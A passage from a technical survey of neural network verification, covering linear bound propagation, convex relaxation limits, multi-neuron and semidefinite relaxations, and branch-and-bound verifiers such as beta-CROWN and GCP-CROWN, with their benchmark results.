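The procedure above assumes that each layer receives inputs only from the layer before it, but many networks have other connections. In a residual network, for example, a block adds its input to its result. The open-source library auto_LiRPA, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues released in 2020, applies backward substitution to any computation graph without loops. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges show which results it uses.

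The library works through the graph from the output to the inputs. At each node, it replaces the node's result with a linear bound in terms of the node's inputs. If several later nodes use the same result, it processes all of them and adds up the coefficients before replacing that result. For example, in ReLU(z) − z with z in [−2, 2], z reaches the output along two paths. ReLU's linear upper bound contributes 0.5·z + 1 and the direct path contributes −z. Their sum, 1 − 0.5·z, is at most 2, which is the true maximum, while interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4. To support a new operation, a programmer only has to supply linear upper and lower bounds for it.

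The graph can also include components that are not neural networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify controllers that steer a physical system over many time steps. They build a single graph containing a copy of the controller and the system's equations of motion for each time step, and bound the nonlinear equations above and below by linear functions. The resulting bounds reflect how the state at each step depends on earlier states. A verifier that computed a separate enclosure at every step would lose some of this dependence.

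Backward substitution also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which run many identical calculations at once. Its main operation is multiplying large matrices, which also accounts for most of the computation in training a network. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so the verifier can bound them all in parallel. It can also process many images, or many parts of a divided query, in one batch. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that is just as precise and significantly faster on most networks.

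### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues measured how far Fast-Lin falls short of an exact answer. For 100 MNIST images, they computed the largest ε for which Fast-Lin proves that no change of up to ε makes the network assign one randomly chosen wrong class. They then used Reluplex to find the size of the smallest change that does, which was possible only on tiny networks. With 20 neurons per layer, the smallest change averaged 0.078 for a two-layer network and 0.068 for a three-layer one. Fast-Lin certified 0.031 and 0.023, or 40% and 34% of those distances, and was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. A linear programming method that was much slower than Fast-Lin certified radii only 3% and 7% larger.

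On larger networks, Reluplex did not finish in a reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues compared the certified radii with the smallest changes that attacks could find. All values are averages over images with a random target class, and the times are for a single processor core:

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Smallest attack | CROWN time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 0.2 s |
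| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.148 | 1.4 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.022 | 16.7 s |

CROWN's better slopes increased the certified radius by 9% with two layers and by 26% with seven. The radii found by attacks were still much larger, and on MNIST the ratio grew with depth, from about 4 with two layers to 13 with four. The exact radius lies between the certified one and the attack's. On the tiny networks, the attacks came within 20% of the exact value, so loose bounds probably account for most of the gap here too. The certified radii are also small in absolute terms. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0017 is less than half of one of the 255 steps in a digital photograph. It also covers only one wrong class per image, whereas local robustness requires a proof against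 all nine.

Singh and colleagues fixed ε and counted how many images each verifier could prove robust, out of the correctly classified ones among the first 100 test images. They compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ, but not with an exact solver or with plain interval analysis. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepPoly was both the fastest and the most precise of the four. For larger networks they compared it only with DeepZ:

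| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
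| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly's advantage was greatest on the fully connected networks, where it was also faster, by a factor of up to 7 on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues found that it left fewer neurons unstable than DeepZ did, which probably explains part of the gain.

The convolutional networks in the table were all trained with DiffAI, and on these DeepPoly gained little over DeepZ and took longer. On the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons at ε = 0.1, DeepPoly took 50 seconds per image and DeepZ took 5. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, so most coefficients are zero, and DeepZ's zonotope code made better use of this. At ε = 0.2, DeepZ proved slightly more images robust, which is possible because its parallel lines sometimes give the better final bound, as they do for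 the query y ≥ x1 above.

DeepPoly also proved robustness for an image of a handwritten 3 rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, with each pixel also changed by up to 0.001. A single box that contains all the rotated images also contains many images that are not rotations of the 3, and the proof failed on it. Singh and colleagues then divided the range into 220 half-degree intervals and enclosed the images for each interval in a separate box. To make each box tight enough, they first had to divide its interval into 300 smaller ones. DeepPoly proved all 220 cases, and the whole analysis took about eight minutes. Dividing the range was practical because only the angle varied widely, and the same approach would not work for 784 independent pixels.

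### Linear bounds in 2026

Akinwande and colleagues describe linear bound propagation as the basis of the best current neural network verifiers. They report that with optimised slopes it gives bounds competitive with those from linear programming and still runs efficiently on GPUs, but that these bounds may be too loose to prove a property on their own. Leading verifiers therefore use them inside branch and bound, where each split produces subproblems with fewer unstable neurons. Methods such as beta-CROWN also include each split's assumptions when computing the bounds. *Fast and Complete* was an early use of linear bounds in branch and bound, and was up to five times as fast as the best complete verifiers of its time.

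In branch and bound, a single linear bound does not have to settle the whole query, so speed can matter more than precision. A verifier that computes a slightly looser bound in a tenth of the time can examine ten times as many cases in the same time. The best tradeoff between speed and precision depends on how much each split tightens the bounds and how much precision the verifier loses by bounding every neuron separately.

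## What is lost by bounding each neuron separately

No choice of slopes brings the upper bound on the example network below 3, although the true maximum is 2. To measure how much of such an error comes from treating neurons one at a time, a verifier can give each ReLU its tightest convex relaxation in terms of its own input and solve the resulting problem exactly.

### The triangle relaxation

Take an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output h. The triangle relaxation allows every pair (z, h) that satisfies

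h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These pairs form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph, the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation that uses only z and h can be tighter. DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one of the two lower lines. For l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle has an area of 2, half the area of the DeepPoly or DeepZ relaxation.

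The verifier combines the triangles in a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The variables are the inputs and every neuron's z and h. The constraints are the input box, one equation per weighted sum and three inequalities per unstable neuron. The largest output that satisfies all these constraints is an upper bound on the network's true output.

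The linear program includes both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so there is no slope to choose. Averaging them with weights 1 − α and α gives h ≥ α·z, and by linear programming duality, some choice of weights gives the program's best bound. So if l and u are fixed for every neuron, alpha-CROWN reaches the same bound when it finds the best slopes.

In the example, the linear program still returns 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 equal 1. The triangles allow each ReLU to output up to 1.5 there, for a total of 3, while the real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2.

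### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that no verifier in a large class can give tighter bounds than this linear program. The class includes every method that replaces each ReLU with convex bounds in terms of its own input, such as interval analysis, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that start from the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem. It excludes exact solvers, branch and bound, semidefinite relaxations and methods that relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it.

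To measure the limit in practice, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, then one more for each wrong class. They estimated that ten MNIST images on a network with 10,000 neurons would require about 100,000 programs, or 11 days of computation at ten seconds each. The whole study used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

They compared the result with the Wong–Kolter procedure, a fast linear method equivalent to Fast-Lin, and with an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Adversarial training means training on images altered by an attack. The figures are certified accuracy on MNIST, except in the last column, which gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which nobody found a counterexample.

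| Training | ε | Fast linear bounds | Full linear program | Exact solver | Not refuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For provability | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| For provability | 0.2 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
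| For provability | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

In the first four rows, the exact solver often ran out of time, so the true value lies between the last two columns. The linear program closed less than half of the gap between the fast method and even the lower of those two values. With ordinary training and ε = 0.02, for instance, it closed 8.7 points of a gap of at least 21.6.

On the networks trained to have tight bounds under the Wong–Kolter procedure, the exact solver finished, and the linear program closed 28% of the gap at ε = 0.1, 78% at 0.2 and 95% at 0.3. So the barrier matters much less on some networks than on others. However, the network for ε = 0.3 is not much use as a classifier, because it misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

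A second experiment covered larger networks, but only ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change found by an attack was roughly 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear program could certify. This is weaker evidence, because an attack may miss smaller changes.

### Using what the neurons have in common

The missing information in the example is a relation between z1 and z2. Since z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the sum |z1| + |z2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 2 on the input square. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, so

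y = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

If a verifier uses only the separate bounds |z1| ≤ 2 and |z2| ≤ 2, it gets y ≤ x1 + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3 on y. With the joint constraint, it gets y ≤ x1 + 1, which gives the exact maximum of 2 and proves the original query, that y is at most 2.5.

A verifier can also obtain 2 by bounding each ReLU separately, if it uses the individual inputs instead of their sum. ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, and the two bounds add up to 2. The limit of 3 therefore applies only to methods that describe a ReLU through its total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea into a verifier. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier adds them only as needed. Its fast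 propagation-based version proved more than the full triangle program could.

### Multi-neuron constraints

kPoly, also known as k-ReLU, was the first verifier to use constraints on several ReLUs at once. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It takes a group of up to k unstable neurons in one layer and bounds the sums and differences of their inputs. In the example, these are z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, which both lie in [−2, 2]. It then computes a convex hull for the group's inputs and outputs together, which here contains the constraint y ≤ x1 + 1.

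Computing a joint hull for a group of neurons takes much more computation than drawing two lines per neuron. A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the hull has to cover all of them in 2k dimensions. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so the verifier has to select which groups to use. PRIMA, a successor from 2022, approximates the hulls instead of computing them exactly, which loses some precision but makes it practical to use more groups.

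Partial multi-neuron relaxation, published in May 2026, spends this effort on only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, built it into the complete verifier Marabou. After a first pass with DeepPoly, the method scores the unstable neurons by how much their looseness seems to affect the output and selects two or three from a single layer. It generates 4 joint inequalities for two neurons or 20 for three, and finds a valid constant for each by checking every combination of active and inactive states. It then tightens the other neurons' bounds with linear programs. One of its inequalities for the example would be

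h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ t.

The left side equals x1 when both neurons are active, x2 when only the first is, −x2 when only the second is, and −x1 when neither is. All four are at most 1, so t = 1, whereas adding the two separate upper lines gives t = 2.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, using the maximum norm and radii from 0.02 to 0.08. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds on a dual-core machine. They replaced only Marabou's initial bounds and kept DeepPoly for the later search. The table gives the number of queries solved, with the average time for those queries in brackets. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

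| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
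| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

Joint constraints for a few selected neurons solved 301 of the 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly alone and 94 for joint constraints on nearly all neurons. About two thirds of the gain over DeepPoly came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. The last four rows concern one image, the first in the MNIST test set. A query counts as solved if it ends in either a proof or a counterexample, so these numbers are not certified accuracies. Shmuel and Katz wrote the "nearly all neurons" version themselves and did not run kPoly or PRIMA, so their results don't show how the new method compares with those tools.

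Some verifiers derive joint constraints, called cutting planes, during a branch-and-bound search instead.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations describe all neurons in a layer jointly through products of their values. The equation h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. The relaxation introduces a variable for each product of two values, such as h² or h·z, and arranges these variables in a matrix. A matrix of true products is always positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite but does not require its entries to be true products, which makes the problem convex.

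With n neurons, the matrix has about n² entries. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe direct semidefinite methods as too computationally demanding to use above about 10,000 neurons. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation, which takes less computation, is sometimes tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, for example when each layer has only one neuron.

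SDP-CROWN, which Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the computation enough to apply the idea to larger networks. It is designed for input regions in the Euclidean norm, where the sum of the squared changes is at most ρ². If the inputs of the example lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1, then z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) is at most 2. Bounding each neuron separately allows |z1| and |z2| to both reach √2, which gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41 and an upper bound of 2.41. Under the joint constraint, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2, so y ≤ x1 + 1, which again gives the exact maximum of 2.

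The advantage grows with the number of neurons. If n values lie in a ball of radius r, the sum of their absolute values is at most √n·r, but separate intervals allow n·r. For 100 neurons, the interval bound is ten times larger. SDP-CROWN adds such constraints to the linear bounds using a formula derived from the semidefinite relaxation, without solving a semidefinite program. The rest of the computation is ordinary backward substitution.

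A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, stretched in some directions and flattened in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be far too wide in the flat directions. The affine-image version of November 2026 keeps the tilted ellipsoid and optimises the slopes of the linear bounds freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from alpha-CROWN. Enforcing the full semidefinite condition would be too slow, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that a graphics processor can check quickly, especially for convolutional layers.

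They tested both versions on convolutional networks trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. They applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. The table shows certified accuracy, average time and, in the last column, the share of images for which attacks failed to change the network's classification.

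| Network | ρ | alpha-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Not refuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 3% (2 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 5% (2 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
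| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The affine-image method beat beta-CROWN even without branch and bound. Beta-CROWN certified between 2.5% and 29.5% of images on these networks, with up to 150 seconds per image.

On nine more networks, trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, the original SDP-CROWN certified between 32.5% and 81.5%, and the affine-image version between 44% and 84%. Much of that success is due to the training, since multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which takes about a second or less, already certified between 29% and 77.5%.

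These radii are not comparable with the ε of a box. With ρ = 0.15, an attacker can change one pixel of an MNIST image by 0.15 or all 784 by about 0.005 each, whereas a box with ε = 0.15 allows a change of 0.15 in every pixel at once. The method extends to other norms in theory, but the experiments do not measure how well it would do on boxes.

### Can a convex relaxation be exact?

The bound of 3 applies to one network on one input region. A different network that computes the same function could have tighter bounds, as with the two ramp networks under interval analysis. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked when such a network exists. They call an analysis precise for a network if it returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box in the network's domain.

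For functions of one input the answers are mostly positive. They concern continuous functions made of finitely many straight pieces:

- Interval analysis is precise for some network computing any such function that never changes direction, but not for |x|.
- DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also handle every convex function of this kind.
- A multi-neuron relaxation that treats a whole layer jointly can handle all of them, with a single hidden layer.

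Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing the two-input function max(x1, x2) can be analysed precisely with the triangle relaxation. Every such network has a small neighbourhood around some point with x1 = x2 in which each ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on the line x1 = x2. In that neighbourhood, replacing the network with x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) does not loosen the triangle bounds. But on the unit square this simpler network gets an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Rescaling shows that its bound is also too loose on the small neighbourhood, so the original network's bound must be too loose there as well.

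For a network that only approximates max, the bounds can still be arbitrarily close to the true ones. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved this even for interval analysis.

Joint constraints can make the analysis of the simple max network exact if they relate the ReLU's output to all inputs of its layer. Such a relaxation includes the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out that kPoly does not help here, because the network has only one unstable neuron and kPoly then reduces to the triangle relaxation.

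Even stronger relaxations give imprecise bounds on some networks. Mao and colleagues consider the tightest possible relaxation of one layer at a time, the convex hull of all the layer's inputs and outputs. They prove that for any input polytope and any error T, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation is wrong by at least T. In their example, the first layer of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which every convex set containing the first two points must include. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the first layer can output but 0 at (1, 1). The lower bound is therefore at most 0, and multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error.

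Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem. If a relaxation covers any fixed share of the layers below 100%, one can add layers that pass their values on unchanged until no jointly relaxed group spans the critical part of the network. These theorems fix the relaxation first and then construct a network for which it is imprecise. They show that no such relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself, but not that its errors are typically large on trained networks.

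Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any ReLU network and one fixed input polytope, there is a network that computes the same function on that polytope and has exact bounds under the layer-by-layer hull. This is a much weaker requirement than precision on every box, and even interval analysis can meet it. In the example, we can replace y with 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which is the same function on the input square. Interval analysis puts y in [0, 4], so 2 − y lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU in [0, 2] and the new output in [0, 2], which is exact. This replacement requires knowing the true maximum of y already, so it cannot be used to find it. Mao and colleagues use the same kind of clipping in their proof and say that it is not a practical method.

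Dividing the problem into cases is a practical way to get exact answers. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a search that uses the layer-by-layer hull needs no more cases than one that uses single-neuron relaxations and stops only when every neuron is stable. In one of their examples, it needs exponentially fewer cases than a search with DeepPoly. But computing these hulls for large networks takes a great deal of computation, so a search with fewer cases isn't necessarily faster.

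## Branch and bound: complete answers and their cost

Branch and bound turns a fast but imprecise bounding method into a complete verifier. If the bound on the whole input region is too loose to decide the query, the verifier splits the region into cases and bounds each separately. The bounds for each case are usually tighter because fewer neurons are unstable or their inputs vary less.

### The algorithm

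The verifier keeps a list of open cases. At first the list has one entry, the whole input region.

1. Take a case from the list and compute a bound. If the bound proves the property for that case, discard it.
2. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop: the property is false.
3. If it finds none, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, which proves the property, or until time runs out.

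The cases form a tree with the original query at its root. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports trees of between 163 and 2,535 cases for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In at least 96% of the steps down these trees, the bound did not get worse. The paper's method uses this pattern to fix several neurons at once and skip the cases in between, which reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

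If the property is true, the verifier has to prove every branch of the tree, so the order of the cases makes little difference. A single counterexample ends the search when the property is false, so a good attack in step 2 can save nearly all the work. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual gradient attack with an exact description of the network. It writes each unstable neuron's input as z = p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0, so that p equals ReLU(z). A local optimiser then looks for the smallest margin. Any solution it finds is a real run of the network, so a negative margin gives a counterexample. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method found smaller margins than projected gradient descent.

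### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

Input splitting cuts the interval of one input in two. ReLU splitting fixes the state of one unstable neuron, so one case assumes z ≤ 0 and the other z ≥ 0.

Take the query that y is at most 2.5 in the example network, where bounding each neuron separately gives 3. ReLU splitting on z1 and then z2 proves it:

- z1 ≤ 0: y = ReLU(z2), which is at most 2.
- z1 ≥ 0: y ≤ z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 3. This is too loose, so the verifier splits on z2.
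- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0: y = z1, at most 2.
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0: y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, at most 2.

Three final cases cover the whole square, and each has a bound of 2. The hand proof at the start used four cases because it also split the case z1 ≤ 0.

Now cut the interval of x1 at 0 instead. On the left half, y is at most 4/3. On the right half, z1 and z2 both lie in [−1, 2], so the upper line for each ReLU is 2(z + 1)/3 and

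y ≤ (4/3)·x1 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3,

or about 2.67, which is still too loose. A second cut at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4 and completes the proof. Input splitting needs three cases here too, but it does worse on tighter queries. To prove that y is at most 2.01, it has to cut x1 eight times, until the rightmost strip is less than 0.01 wide, while the same three ReLU cases are still enough. It never manages to prove that y is at most 2, because the box that touches the corner (1, 1) always gets a bound slightly above 2.

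Input splitting also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each, and 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for an MNIST image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, therefore recommend splitting inputs for benchmarks such as ACAS Xu, but split ReLUs on image networks. The worst case for ReLU splitting depends only on the number of unstable neurons.

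### Beta-CROWN: putting the split into the bound

In the case z1 ≤ 0 above, the verifier used the assumption only to replace ReLU(z1) with 0. It then took the maximum over the whole square, including the half that the assumption excludes. The resulting bound is sound but can be looser than necessary. Akinwande and colleagues point out that a split may not tighten a linear bound at all if the verifier ignores the split's assumption when computing the bound. A linear program can include the assumption as a constraint, but linear programming solvers are slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

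Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include it in backward substitution through a multiplier. Suppose a case assumes z ≤ 0, and the verifier needs an upper bound on a linear function g of the inputs. For any number β ≥ 0, the term −β·z is at least 0 everywhere in the case, so adding it to g cannot lower g there. It follows that

(maximum of g over the case) ≤ (maximum of g − β·z over the whole box).

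The verifier can compute the right-hand side directly, as in ordinary backward substitution. If the case assumes z ≥ 0, the verifier adds β·z instead.

For example, suppose the verifier has to maximise x1 + 0.5·x2 over the square in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Without the multiplier, the bound is 1.5. With it, the function becomes

(1 − β)·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2,

whose maximum over the square is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|. At β = 0.25 this is 1, and for any β from 0.5 to 1 it is 0.5. That is the exact answer, since x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 satisfy the assumption and give 0.5. At β = 2 the bound is 2.5, which is still sound but worse than having no multiplier.

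In a deep network, every split neuron has its own multiplier. When backward substitution reaches the neuron's layer, the verifier adds β to the coefficient of z or subtracts β from it, then continues as usual. A pass therefore takes about as long as in CROWN. The verifier optimises the multipliers the same way alpha-CROWN optimises its slopes, and every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best slopes and multipliers, the bound equals that of the linear program with the split constraints, provided both use the same bounds for the hidden neurons.

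Multipliers are also what makes the search complete. Imagine that the network has a third neuron with input z3 = x1 + x2 − 1. No input satisfies both z1 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0. Plain CROWN still computes a bound for this empty case. If that bound is too loose, the verifier can get stuck, because once it has fixed every neuron there is nothing left to split. Beta-CROWN can use the same β for both assumptions, which adds

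−β·(x1 + x2) + β·(x1 + x2 − 1) = −β

to the function. By increasing β, the verifier can push the upper bound as low as it likes and discard the case. In a case that does contain inputs and has every neuron fixed, the network is linear and the best multipliers give its exact maximum.

### Thousands of cases at once

A graphics processor can bound many cases in one batch, because they share the network's weight matrices and differ only in their bounds, slopes and multipliers. The table compares verifiers on CIFAR-10 Base, a small convolutional network from the oval20 benchmark, using 100 queries with a one-hour limit each. The averages count a timeout as 3,600 seconds.

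| Verifier | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR (linear programs) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* (no multipliers) | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Mixed-integer solver with alpha-CROWN bounds | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

Beta-CROWN processed about 4,000 times as many cases per second as BaBSR. Newer hardware may explain some of that gap, because the BaBSR figures come from an earlier publication.

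The choice of neuron to split also matters. BaBSR's rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching uses such estimates to choose a few candidates, then computes an actual bound for each and takes the best. It is the rule used for the beta-CROWN figures in the table. With BaBSR's rule instead, beta-CROWN needed 226 seconds and about 510,000 cases.

If the search stops early, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still a sound bound for the whole region. Wang and colleagues compared their method, beta-CROWN, with verifiers that relax several neurons jointly. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN proved 15.8% of 1,000 images robust, PRIMA 59.8% and beta-CROWN 72.7%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. Beta-CROWN took 7 seconds per image and PRIMA took 42. On this network, splitting with single-neuron relaxations proved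 more images robust in less time than a more precise relaxation without splitting.

### Mixed-integer programs and cutting planes

One can also state the whole query as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output h gets a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b), b is 0 or 1.

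These constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, they reduce to the triangle relaxation.

General-purpose solvers for such programs also use branch and bound. They are slow on large networks but good at finding cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an extra linear inequality that holds for every solution with whole-number b but excludes some of the fractional solutions that the relaxation allows. The joint constraint y ≤ x1 + 1 from the previous section is a valid cut for the example.

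GCP-CROWN (Zhang et al., 2022) extends beta-CROWN to arbitrary cuts. Each cut gets a multiplier, just as a split does, and can involve the variables z, h and b from any layers. A mixed-integer solver with branching turned off searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases. The cuts reduced the average number of cases on CIFAR-10 Base by almost 99%. GCP-CROWN solved all 300 oval20 queries, averaging under five seconds on each of the benchmark's three networks. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it proved twice as many properties as the best entrants in the 2021 competition.

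The mixed-integer solver is the bottleneck on larger networks, where it may not return any cuts before time runs out. Two benchmarks from 2024, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, have 200 instances each and use networks with millions of parameters. GCP-CROWN proved 119 instances on cifar100 and 134 on tinyimagenet, no more than beta-CROWN's 119 and 135.

### Reusing what the search has already proved

In ordinary branch and bound, the verifier learns nothing from a finished case that it can use in another. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, changed this with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs at which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the verifier can add the cut

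b1 + b3 ≥ 1.

This cut excludes real inputs, but only inputs for which the property is already proved.

Such a cut adds nothing in the same search tree, because every other branch already differs from the finished one in at least one of these neurons. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works without them. If neuron 3 is unnecessary, the cut becomes b1 ≥ 1, which removes half of all combinations. BICCOS also starts with several small trees that split on different neurons, because a cut from one tree can help in another. It needs no mixed-integer solver. It proved 125 instances on cifar100 and 140 on tinyimagenet, six and five more than beta-CROWN.

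NeuralSAT stores similar information as logical clauses. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) adapts a method from solvers for logical formulas. One part of the verifier chooses neuron states, and another uses relaxations to check whether a counterexample with those states is possible. If not, NeuralSAT records a clause that rules out that combination, such as "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active". If the search later makes neuron 1 active, the clause forces neuron 2 to be active. The solver can also restart an unpromising search while keeping its clauses.

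Clauses can also carry over to other queries. When someone searches for the largest ε at which an image is robust, a combination of states that cannot give a counterexample at ε = 0.1 cannot give one at ε = 0.05 either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this reuse is sound whenever the new query has a smaller input region and allows no additional violations. Reusing clauses in the verifier Marabou made series of related queries up to 1.9 times as fast.

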